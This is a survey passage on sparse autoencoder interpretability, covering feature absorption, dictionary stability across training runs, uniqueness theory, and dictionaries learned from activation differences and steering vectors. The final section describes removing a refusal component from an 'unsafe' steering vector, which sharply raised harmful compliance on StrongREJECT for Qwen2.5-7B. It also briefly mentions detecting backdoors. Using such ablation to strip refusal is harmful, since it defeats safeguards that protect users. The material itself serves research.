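Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the last. If the parent latent is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs nothing of p + c, and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent is active, the error is 1. The second, third and fourth groups have the same extra error when the parent is inactive, since they don't include the "short" latent either. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but now it adds 4 to the loss. This discourages absorption only if the parent is in an earlier group than the child. When both are in the same group,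 the original incentive to absorb remains.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that also activated on "Lily".

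Bussmann and colleagues compared the 65,536-latent version with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Both had about 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The drop in absorption is large for such a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer. Merging seems to decline too. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka atoms and 55% in the BatchTopK atoms, which suggests that the Matryoshka atoms share fewer components. Bussmann and colleagues also tried giving the larger groups more weight in the loss, which improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but brought back some of the absorption.

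Matryoshka SAEs have not clearly solved the problem. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features in advance, these SAEs were no better than other kinds, and they were somewhat worse with many active latents. They also recovered almost none of the known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

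### Building a tree into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which latents are parents of which others, so researchers have to infer this afterwards. They usually call one latent a parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test produces many false parents. One latent with no clear meaning was active on 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it counted as the parent of a latent for politics.

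Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and require the parent and child atoms to both point substantially along it. The politics latent fails this test as a child of the time latent, but two latents for more specific time expressions pass.

The Tree SAE assigns parents to latents during training. It arranges the latents in layers, and a latent can be active only when its parent in an earlier layer is active. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. This encourages parents and children to contribute to the same concept. The training procedure periodically moves dead latents to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

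On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, did slightly worse on merging, and reconstructed the activations better. They also produced far more parent–child pairs that met both conditions, though this comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs because their design guarantees the first condition for pairs in the tree. The second condition is more informative because the design only encourages it.

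Cao and colleagues report that their SAEs have many dead latents and that some of the pairs still fail the second condition. The rule for activating a child checks only whether the parent's strength is above zero, so it doesn't by itself prevent the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues saw in their artificial data. Each latent can also have only one parent, so a latent for Einstein could go under scientists or Germany but not both, and a latent for red squares could go under red or square but not both.

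## Whether there is one correct dictionary

If a network's activations have one correct dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs that start training from different random weights should end up with the same latents, apart from their order. Usually they don't, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, often fewer than 50% of latents match. Peng and colleagues argue that a unique dictionary may still exist, and that SAEs recover its most common parts first.

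### Same data, different starting weights

Comparing two dictionaries requires a matching rule, because latent 17 in one SAE has no connection with latent 17 in the other. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two latents' atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other to maximize the average cosine. They do this once with the atoms and once with the encoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

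By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with 33,000 latents on the smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

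The unmatched latents had worse descriptions on average, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had no similar latent. So a single training run misses some latents that another run would find.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local minima where training can settle. They conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

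### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues think a correct set of units should be unique, complete and impossible to divide further, which requires more than agreement between runs. They tested divisibility with meta-SAEs, which split the Einstein latent into parts. To test completeness, they inserted single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

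If inserting a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing something. If the error rises, the latent duplicates existing ones and has to replace them. With GPT-2 SAEs of 768 and 1,536 latents, most inserted latents whose atoms had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary reduced the error, and most of the others increased it. Leask and colleagues moved in stages from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by inserting the latents that added something missing and swapping those that duplicated existing ones. The error fell on average at each stage.

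The new latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but there could still be a correct dictionary that is larger. The swaps are harder to reconcile with that idea, because some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Increasing the size therefore also changes how the dictionary divides information it already covered.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

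Comparing two SAEs can't distinguish a latent that appears in nearly every SAE from one that appears in half of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom whose cosine similarity to that latent's atom was at least 0.7.

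On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. They removed random groups of each kind, and made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents tend to respond to fragments of spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

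The share of latents that recur fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights. Recurrence therefore also passes the random-network control, which automatic descriptions fail, so it is better evidence of something the network learned.

The choice of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for the same layer show:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
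| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Choosing an SAE by stability alone would be a mistake. The L1 penalty rewards merged atoms and absorption in every run, so 96 SAEs could all learn the same wrong atom.

### Different atoms in the same subspace

Two SAEs can have different atoms and still cover the same region of the space. You can make any arrow on a sheet of paper by scaling and adding two arrows that aren't parallel, so one SAE might learn one pair and another SAE a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that this explains many unstable latents.

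One experiment trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these features, 80 had general directions and 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is expected because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a code that uses them isn't unique.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable atoms also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable atoms. This supports the explanation, but the region is not small. By their measure, the unstable atoms spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the space has, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would already overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way. (Continuous concepts, a later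 topic, may produce the same ambiguity.)

### Training data and surplus latents

In the GPT-2 experiment, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with an SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the large-data SAE under Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. At 25 million vectors, reconstruction was already close to that of the large-data SAE, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the atoms have stopped changing. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two dictionaries become more similar with more data if the loss has a single best dictionary and training approaches it.

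They also report a looser measure, which requires the same partner for atoms and encoder directions but sets no minimum cosine. It was already 67% at 5 million vectors. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of their three examples of matched latents, the partners have the same index number in both SAEs, including a pair whose directions barely align. This would be unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents.

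Part of the instability may come from dictionaries that are too large. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that survived training, the share that matched across seeds by the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving roughly 1,700 out of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with so few latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

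Baselines also vary widely between studies. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their atoms had a cosine above 0.7 with an atom from another seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 8,192 latents on the same layer of the same model, and 64% of their atoms had such a match in both of the other two seeds. Dictionary size, training length and other details of the setup can evidently affect agreement between seeds as much as the model does.

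### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues ask what follows if the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true. They postulate that every activation vector is a sum of at most K out of M atoms, which they call atomic features, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that the atoms satisfy a form of the restricted isometry property, which makes the sparse code recoverable.

Suppose that someone proposes a competing dictionary with m atoms, also well-behaved in this sense, which rebuilds every vector exactly with at most k atoms at a time. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it meets any one of three conditions:

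- it has the same size and uses as many atoms at a time (m = M and k = K)
- it uses fewer atoms at a time (k < K), whatever its size
- it is smaller and uses less than twice as many atoms at a time (m < M and k < 2K).

The uniqueness theorem states that any efficient dictionary is the atomic one, possibly with its atoms in a different order. The atomic dictionary meets only the first condition for efficiency, so no dictionary can meet either of the others. This means that no dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K atoms at a time, and any dictionary smaller than the atomic one must use at least 2K for some inputs. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms at a time.

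The theorem also assumes richness, which means that the inputs combine every set of K features in sufficiently varied proportions. For K = 2, if we plot the strengths of any two features against each other for all the inputs that contain only those two, the points must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

The case K = 2 also shows why this assumption helps. The mixtures of atoms 1 and 2 lie in a plane, and the competing dictionary has only finitely many sets of k atoms to rebuild them from. If each set covered only a line in that plane, some mixtures would be left out. One set must therefore span the whole plane, which takes at least two atoms, so k can't be less than K.

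If k is also 2 and the dictionaries are the same size, that set spans the same plane. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along the line through atom 1. The two matching planes in the competing dictionary meet along the same line, and the proof shows that they must share an atom there. That atom is atom 1, and the same argument identifies the others.

For smaller dictionaries, the proof uses a matching argument that links each true atom to the competing atoms in its reconstruction. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linked to at least as many competing atoms, because the true atoms are independent and fewer competing atoms couldn't span them. If the group has at most K true atoms, it is also linked to at most k competing atoms, because a single set of k has to span all mixtures of the group.

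Peng and colleagues proved that if k is less than 2K, these facts about small groups imply that any group of true atoms, whatever its size, is linked to at least as many competing atoms. By Hall's theorem, a classical result about matchings, each true atom can then be paired with a different competing atom. The competing dictionary must therefore contain at least M atoms, so it can't be smaller than the true one. AI helped with the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

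### Why a small dictionary might contain true atoms

A real SAE has too few latents to represent every feature and doesn't reconstruct its inputs exactly, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to it. Peng and colleagues address this case with what they call the recovery principle: as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common.

They illustrate it with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This lets the person describe the pair in one word instead of two. But describing a tree alone requires another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. The vocabulary then has two words, the same as with "tree" and "sidewalk", but a lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one. The invented word is worthwhile only if lone trees and lone sidewalks are rare, as in the calculation for merged atoms.

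The theorem guarantees recovery of an atom if the share of inputs that contain it is at least C·T(m), where C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the m most common. The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents and a loss within a fixed factor of the best possible. In addition, no feature may appear only when another does, and the strengths of the active features must vary over their whole range.

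The guarantee is very weak. If the shares fall as the inverse square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. With 32 active features, the constant in the proof is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. In simulations with eight active features, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is best read as a reason to look for a pattern that experiments must then confirm.

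### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues looked for the pattern in two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 from Google and a Llama-based model from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors for about 90 million texts. The number of active latents, k, rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

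The theory predicts that many atoms in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of atoms (Gemini) and 69% (Nvidia) had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by their strengths across texts instead of by their atoms, the figures were 60% and 66%.

SAEs trained on different data should also share the features common to both datasets. Across pairs of datasets, such as Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia texts, between 26% and 59% of atoms matched. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, produced matches for at most 15% of directions, and typically about 1%. It is a weak baseline, because its directions are known to shift with the data.

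A surprising prediction is that parent features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns a blend of all three, which is active on every pet. With two latents, it learns the blends "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and no latent is active on every pet. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves, so a latent for "pet" returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends "molecules".

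Words that start with "a" followed the predicted pattern. The table follows the latent whose atom lies mostly along the direction for an initial "a", and shows how many of the words with each beginning it detected:

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Over three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), average recovery at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

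But those two sizes were also the only ones with k = 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k, the "a" latent no longer disappeared at some sizes and returned at larger ones. It had probably been missing because those SAEs had too few active latents. The experiment therefore shows that a large dictionary can contain both parents and children without the special losses of Matryoshka and Tree SAEs, but not that size alone brings parents back.

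### How far the two sides disagree

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of atoms matching across seeds falls with SAE size, and took this as a sign that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues found the same decline, from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. But the number of matching atoms rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, as expected if larger SAEs recover more of a fixed list of features while their rarest latents still vary between seeds.

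If that is right, common features should be the stable ones. In the embedding models, the prevalence of a latent predicted well whether it would persist in larger SAEs, at least in SAEs with 16,384 latents or more. In Pythia-70M, how often a latent was active predicted its stability across seeds only weakly, with a score of 0.61 where 0.5 is chance. Lim and colleagues predicted stability better, with a score of 0.82, from the average cosine similarity between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected.

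Matched latents were active on the same tokens (a typical correlation of 0.90), while the second-best matches were not (0.03 or less). This suggests that the matches were not accidents caused by crowding among the atoms. The result is still awkward for the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues explain clusters of similar atoms as molecules with a shared component, so some of the most reproducible latents may be molecules.

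Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, both found that limiting each latent to one partner hardly changes the results. The threshold matters more, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°. The merged atom (r + s)/√2 from the red-square example has a cosine of 0.707 with both r and s, so a latent for red squares would count as a match for a latent for red. Similarly, a "pet + dog" molecule would count as a match for "pet". Some of the 70% that persist across sizes could be matches of this kind. Comparing activation strengths is a better safeguard, because a latent that is active on much less than half of another's inputs will normally fail. About 60% or more of the latents passed that test.

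Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found less agreement between seeds as k, the number of active latents, increased. The extreme case was Pythia-70M with k = 256, where only 3% of latents were stable. Two codes with 256 active latents each can together span all 512 dimensions of that layer, so there is little reason to expect a unique code.

The pattern is harder to interpret at moderate values of k. The theory requires k to be close to the true number of active features, which nobody knows. Setting k to 128 kept parent features from splitting in the embedding models, but it also reduced the share of the 4,096 Gemini atoms that persisted in larger SAEs from 73% to 59%.

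An embedding model summarises a whole text for comparison with other texts. A language-model layer holds a separate vector for each token, and this vector includes details of spelling and position that later layers need. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents respond to such details in particular. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, their results are evidence about embeddings and only suggestive for language models.

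The strongest theoretical objection is that features may violate the uniqueness theorem's richness assumption. If red and square always have equal strengths when they occur together, all their combinations lie on one line, so a merged atom can replace the pair and the theorem doesn't apply. Features that are simply on or off likewise violate the assumption because their strengths never vary. Features that exclude each other, such as red and blue for a single shape, also violate it.

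A child that never occurs without its parent also violates richness, and Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for that case. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs but not unique atoms. With parent atom p and child atom c at strengths u and v, the same vector is

u·p + v·c = (u − v)·p + v·(p + c)

This is absorption, with p + c as the child's new atom. It requires the parent's strength to be at least the child's, because u − v can't be negative. Peng and colleagues exclude absorption by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. In the "short" example both strengths were 1, so absorption was possible.

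Bushnaq's elephant example falls outside the theory for another reason. If whole animals and their attributes are all atoms, the atoms are dependent, and the postulate fails once enough of them can be active together. The three predictions don't test either assumption directly. A direct test would require measuring how independently the strengths of known features vary in a language model, and checking whether its circuits read directions that are mixtures of others.

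## Sparse dictionaries learned from differences

The difference between two activation vectors usually mixes several concepts. SAEs are designed to separate such mixtures, but an ordinary SAE is trained only on whole activation vectors, and it gives misleading results when applied to a difference. Two newer methods train a dictionary on the differences themselves. Under certain assumptions, one of them provably recovers single concepts from pairs of texts that differ in several.

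### Why an ordinary SAE misreads a steering vector

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They appended either the corrigible answer or the other answer to each of 290 multiple-choice questions, and averaged the differences between Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors at the answer letter in the two versions. They ran this mean difference through a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

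The two most active latents had strengths of 95 and 36. When Mayne and colleagues ran a vector of zeros through the SAE, the same two latents were the most active, with strengths of 89 and 36, so the apparent decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's biases. These two latents were also the most active for steering vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

Part of the problem is that a steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation vector, so its dot products with the encoder directions are small compared with the biases. Scaling it up doesn't help, because activation vectors also contain components that are present for every input. For example, they typically have a large negative component along the top latent's encoder direction, and that latent has a large positive bias to cancel it. Subtracting one member of a contrasting pair from the other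 removes this component, so nothing offsets the bias, and scaling the difference can't restore the component.

The other problem is that a steering vector can require negative strengths, which an SAE can't assign. For example, the correct code for red minus blue is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Of the latents that were active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative ones. Roughly half is unsurprising, since swapping the labels reverses the vector. The SAE gives such latents a strength of zero, and sometimes activates an unrelated latent instead. Mayne and colleagues found one latent that was strongly active on the negative prompts, and another that pointed almost the opposite way (cosine −0.82) and was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The steering vector activated the second latent. A researcher would conclude that the vector adds the second latent's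 concept, when it more plausibly removes the first's.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two texts separately and subtracting the codes. The SAE would then receive inputs like those it was trained on, and the difference could include negative values. However, each pair would have two reconstruction errors, and any merged or absorbed latents in the SAE's dictionary would remain.

### Encoding the change between two texts

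Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, learn a new dictionary from the differences. Their example is the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text expresses five concepts, and three of them change: attractiveness, colour and texture. A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) processes such a pair as follows:

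1. Take the model's activation vectors for the two texts, x and x′, at the last token and after the last layer.
2. Subtract them to get x′ − x.
3. Calculate a number for each latent, si = ei·(x′ − x) + ci. There is no ReLU, so a change from pretty to ugly and one from ugly to pretty can use the same latent with opposite signs.
4. Rebuild the difference as s1·d1 + s2·d2 + ... + b.

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping the average size of the code below a limit β. In theory, the size is the number of non-zero entries, but training uses the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). Each learned atom is a candidate steering vector for one concept.

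If activation vectors are sums of feature directions, then so are their differences:

x′ − x = (z1′ − z1)·a1 + (z2′ − z2)·a2 + ... + (zM′ − zM)·aM

Every feature with the same strength in both texts cancels out in the difference. In the example, "round" and "frame" disappear, along with the constant components that caused trouble for the ordinary SAE. This leaves far fewer features for the dictionary to represent, but it can't learn anything about a concept that never changes within a pair. If the other pairs compared two chairs or two lamps, the kind of object would vary a great deal across the dataset but never within a pair, so the SSAE would have no atom for it. A difference also gives only the size of a change, so it doesn't show how pretty the first frame was.

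*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses the same cancellation to isolate what fine-tuning changed. It trains an SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations minus those of the original model.

### What the sparsity limit adds

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the v concepts that vary within pairs, and D the matrix whose columns are the learned atoms. Joshi and colleagues proved that without the limit β, every best solution has the form

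D = A·L

where L is an invertible v × v matrix, and any such matrix will do. The atoms therefore span the right space, but each may be a mixture of all v concepts, and steering with it could change all of them. Undoing the mixture would take extra pairs that differ in a single concept, for every concept.

If β equals the true average number of changes per pair, L can only reorder and rescale the columns of A. Each atom then points along exactly one concept. The proof needs these assumptions:

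- The activation vectors depend linearly on the concepts.
- The v directions are linearly independent, so v can't exceed the number of dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all v dimensions.
- For any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first.
- When several concepts change at once, the sizes of the changes vary continuously and don't keep to fixed proportions.
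- The dictionary has exactly v atoms.

Most pairs can still differ in many concepts, and the concepts can be correlated. The fourth assumption rules out concepts that always change together, as in an example from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where sentiment and topic always shift at the same time. Let a1 be the direction for sentiment and a2 the direction for topic, and compare the correct dictionary with one that contains a1 + a2 and a2:

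| Change in sentiment and topic | Code with a1 and a2 | Code with a1 + a2 and a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and −3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

If all the pairs are like the first two rows, both dictionaries rebuild every difference with two non-zero entries, so counting entries doesn't show which is correct. The third row, where only sentiment changes, favours the dictionary of a1 and a2 over the other. But a dictionary of a1 and a1 + a2 would do as well as the correct one on the first three rows, and the fourth row, where only topic changes, is needed to rule it out.

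The theorem also depends on the assumption that sizes are continuous. Suppose every change has size 1 and the data contain three kinds of pair in equal numbers: sentiment only, topic only, and both. The correct dictionary needs one entry for a sentiment pair, one for a topic pair and two for a pair that changes both. The dictionary with a1 + a2 and a2 needs two, one and one, which is the same total. The theorem therefore doesn't cover concepts that are either on or off.

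The theorem also does not cover the L1 version that Joshi and colleagues train. For any two concepts, the theorem needs only some pairs in which one changes without the other. These pairs can be rare, and other concepts can change in them too. With the L1 version, by the same arithmetic as in the colour-and-shape experiment, merged atoms can have the smaller total unless a fair share of pairs (about a fifth in that example) change only one of the two concepts.

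Linear independence is the strongest assumption. It means the varying concepts are not in superposition, so a single dot product can read each of them exactly. This is why a linear encoder is enough here, whereas an ordinary SAE's encoder has an amortisation gap. But Joshi and colleagues also suggest pairing texts at random. Two random texts can differ in almost any respect, so v would approach the total number of features, which under the superposition hypothesis is larger than the number of dimensions. The guarantee therefore fits narrow datasets much better than random text.

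### Tests on words, sentences and artificial data

Joshi and colleagues first checked the theorem on artificial differences with known concepts. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in each pair, the average correlation between the learned strengths and the true changes was 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an affine baseline.

They then used activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Four small datasets consist of word pairs, with roughly 100 to 200 samples each: English and French names of household objects, masculine and feminine words, pairs that change gender, language or both, and names of professions that change from English to either French or German. Four existing datasets cover truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal, and gender and profession in biographies. The score is again an average correlation, this time between each concept's labels and the latent that matches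 it best. These are the results for Gemma:

| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English/French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

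The SSAE beat the ordinary SAEs on every dataset, but usually by a small margin. Linear probes with access to the labels did better than the SSAE on all four existing datasets. The large gap for French and German nearly disappeared in Pythia, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and a publicly available SAE scored 0.70. On sycophancy in Pythia, the SSAE had the lowest score.

These datasets are also easy tests of the method. Several vary only one concept, so there is nothing to separate. The French and German set has two concepts, but each pair changes only one of them. The artificial data still provides the most demanding test of the theorem.

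Joshi and colleagues also compared each steering vector with the difference between held-out texts that differ in one concept. The SSAE's vectors were generally closer to this difference than those of the other methods. An English-to-French vector learned from professions also worked on household objects, where the vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. When they added the SSAE's gender vector while Gemma continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced", female pronouns became common at a lower steering strength than with a Gemma Scope latent.

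It is less clear that identifiability explains the better steering. In the language-model experiments, the dictionary had as many latents as the activation vector has entries, far more than the number of varying concepts. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds when there are surplus atoms, because an SSAE could use them for common combinations of concepts, just as an ordinary SAE can learn an atom for red squares. When Joshi and colleagues compared the two settings, the score for English/French was 0.99 with the correct number of latents and 0.76 with more. Yet the larger dictionaries gave steering vectors closer to the true differences. If recovering the concepts made steering accurate, accuracy should have fallen with the score.

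### Steering one concept without moving the others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, gave SSAEs a harder test. Two of them, Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar, also worked on the SSAE paper. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and repeated some of them to vary the correlation between positive sentiment and science. Linear probes identified the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9. The SSAEs were the best or close to the best of the unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed level as the correlation approached 1.

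Mueller and colleagues say that the theory predicts this, but it does so only if the correlation between the two concepts is below 1. At exactly 1, no pair of sentences could change one concept without the other, so the fourth assumption would fail.

They then steered with the latent that best matched each concept, setting it to five times its highest normal strength. Probes on the final layer measured the effect on all the concepts. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on unrelated ones. With weakly correlated training data, the SSAEs averaged 0.29 on Pythia and 0.37 on Gemma, so the total effect on unrelated concepts was about three times the intended effect. TopK SAEs averaged 0.84 and 0.45, and also did better than SSAEs when the correlation was strong.

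The theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because it concerns which directions the activation vectors contain, and later layers can use one direction for several purposes. Five times the normal maximum is also a drastic intervention, and a gentler one might have fewer side effects. Still, Mueller and colleagues show that a latent can track a single concept well and yet be a poor tool for changing only that concept.

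### Taking one steering vector apart

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* has the narrower aim of finding the concepts mixed into a steering vector that someone already wants to use. The experiments apply its method, Steering Vector Dissection, to two such vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One is the difference between answers to biomedical questions and answers to general instructions, and the other is the difference between unsafe and safe responses.

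The two sets of texts don't come in matched pairs, so the method pairs individual tokens. It takes each activation vector from the positive set, finds the vector with the highest cosine similarity to it in a batch from the negative set, and subtracts that vector. The closest match will often come from a similar word in a different context, and subtracting it then removes most of the information about the word and leaves the information about the context.

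A BatchTopK SAE then learns to reconstruct these differences from 16 atoms, using an average of four per difference. Its decoder has no constant term, so each reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms. Unlike an SSAE, it allows only non-negative strengths. This restriction is less harmful here than in an ordinary SAE, because all the differences point from the negative set to the positive set, and the SAE can learn an atom that points away from a concept if the data require one.

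To interpret an atom, the researchers steer the model with it and ask a language model to describe how the answers change. Language models also filter the atoms, keeping those that are relevant to the dataset, match their descriptions when tested on new instructions, and don't duplicate each other. For the biomedical vector in Qwen, the atoms that passed this filter at one layer were about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

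The researchers measured how consistently each vector introduced the same concept into answers to 128 unrelated instructions. The surviving atoms were more consistent on average than the original steering vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the eighth, the unsafe vector was itself mostly about cyberattacks.

Filtering accounts for part of this improvement. When the researchers replaced the atoms with randomly chosen difference vectors and applied the same filter, the vectors that passed also tended to be more consistent than the original vector. But only 13 random vectors passed across the eight combinations, compared with 36 of the SAE's atoms, and the atoms were usually more consistent.

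The unsafe vector turned out to contain atoms for refusing or for describing a request as illegal. This would explain why adding the vector often failed to make the models more compliant. The researchers removed the component along one such atom and measured compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a benchmark on which higher scores mean more harmful help:

| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Unsafe vector without refusal |
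|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The effect is large in one case, modest in another and close to zero at the later layers. A second training run gave similar results. These results are better evidence than the descriptions because they confirm a prediction about what removing a particular atom would do. Removing an unrelated atom for comparison would have made the evidence even stronger.

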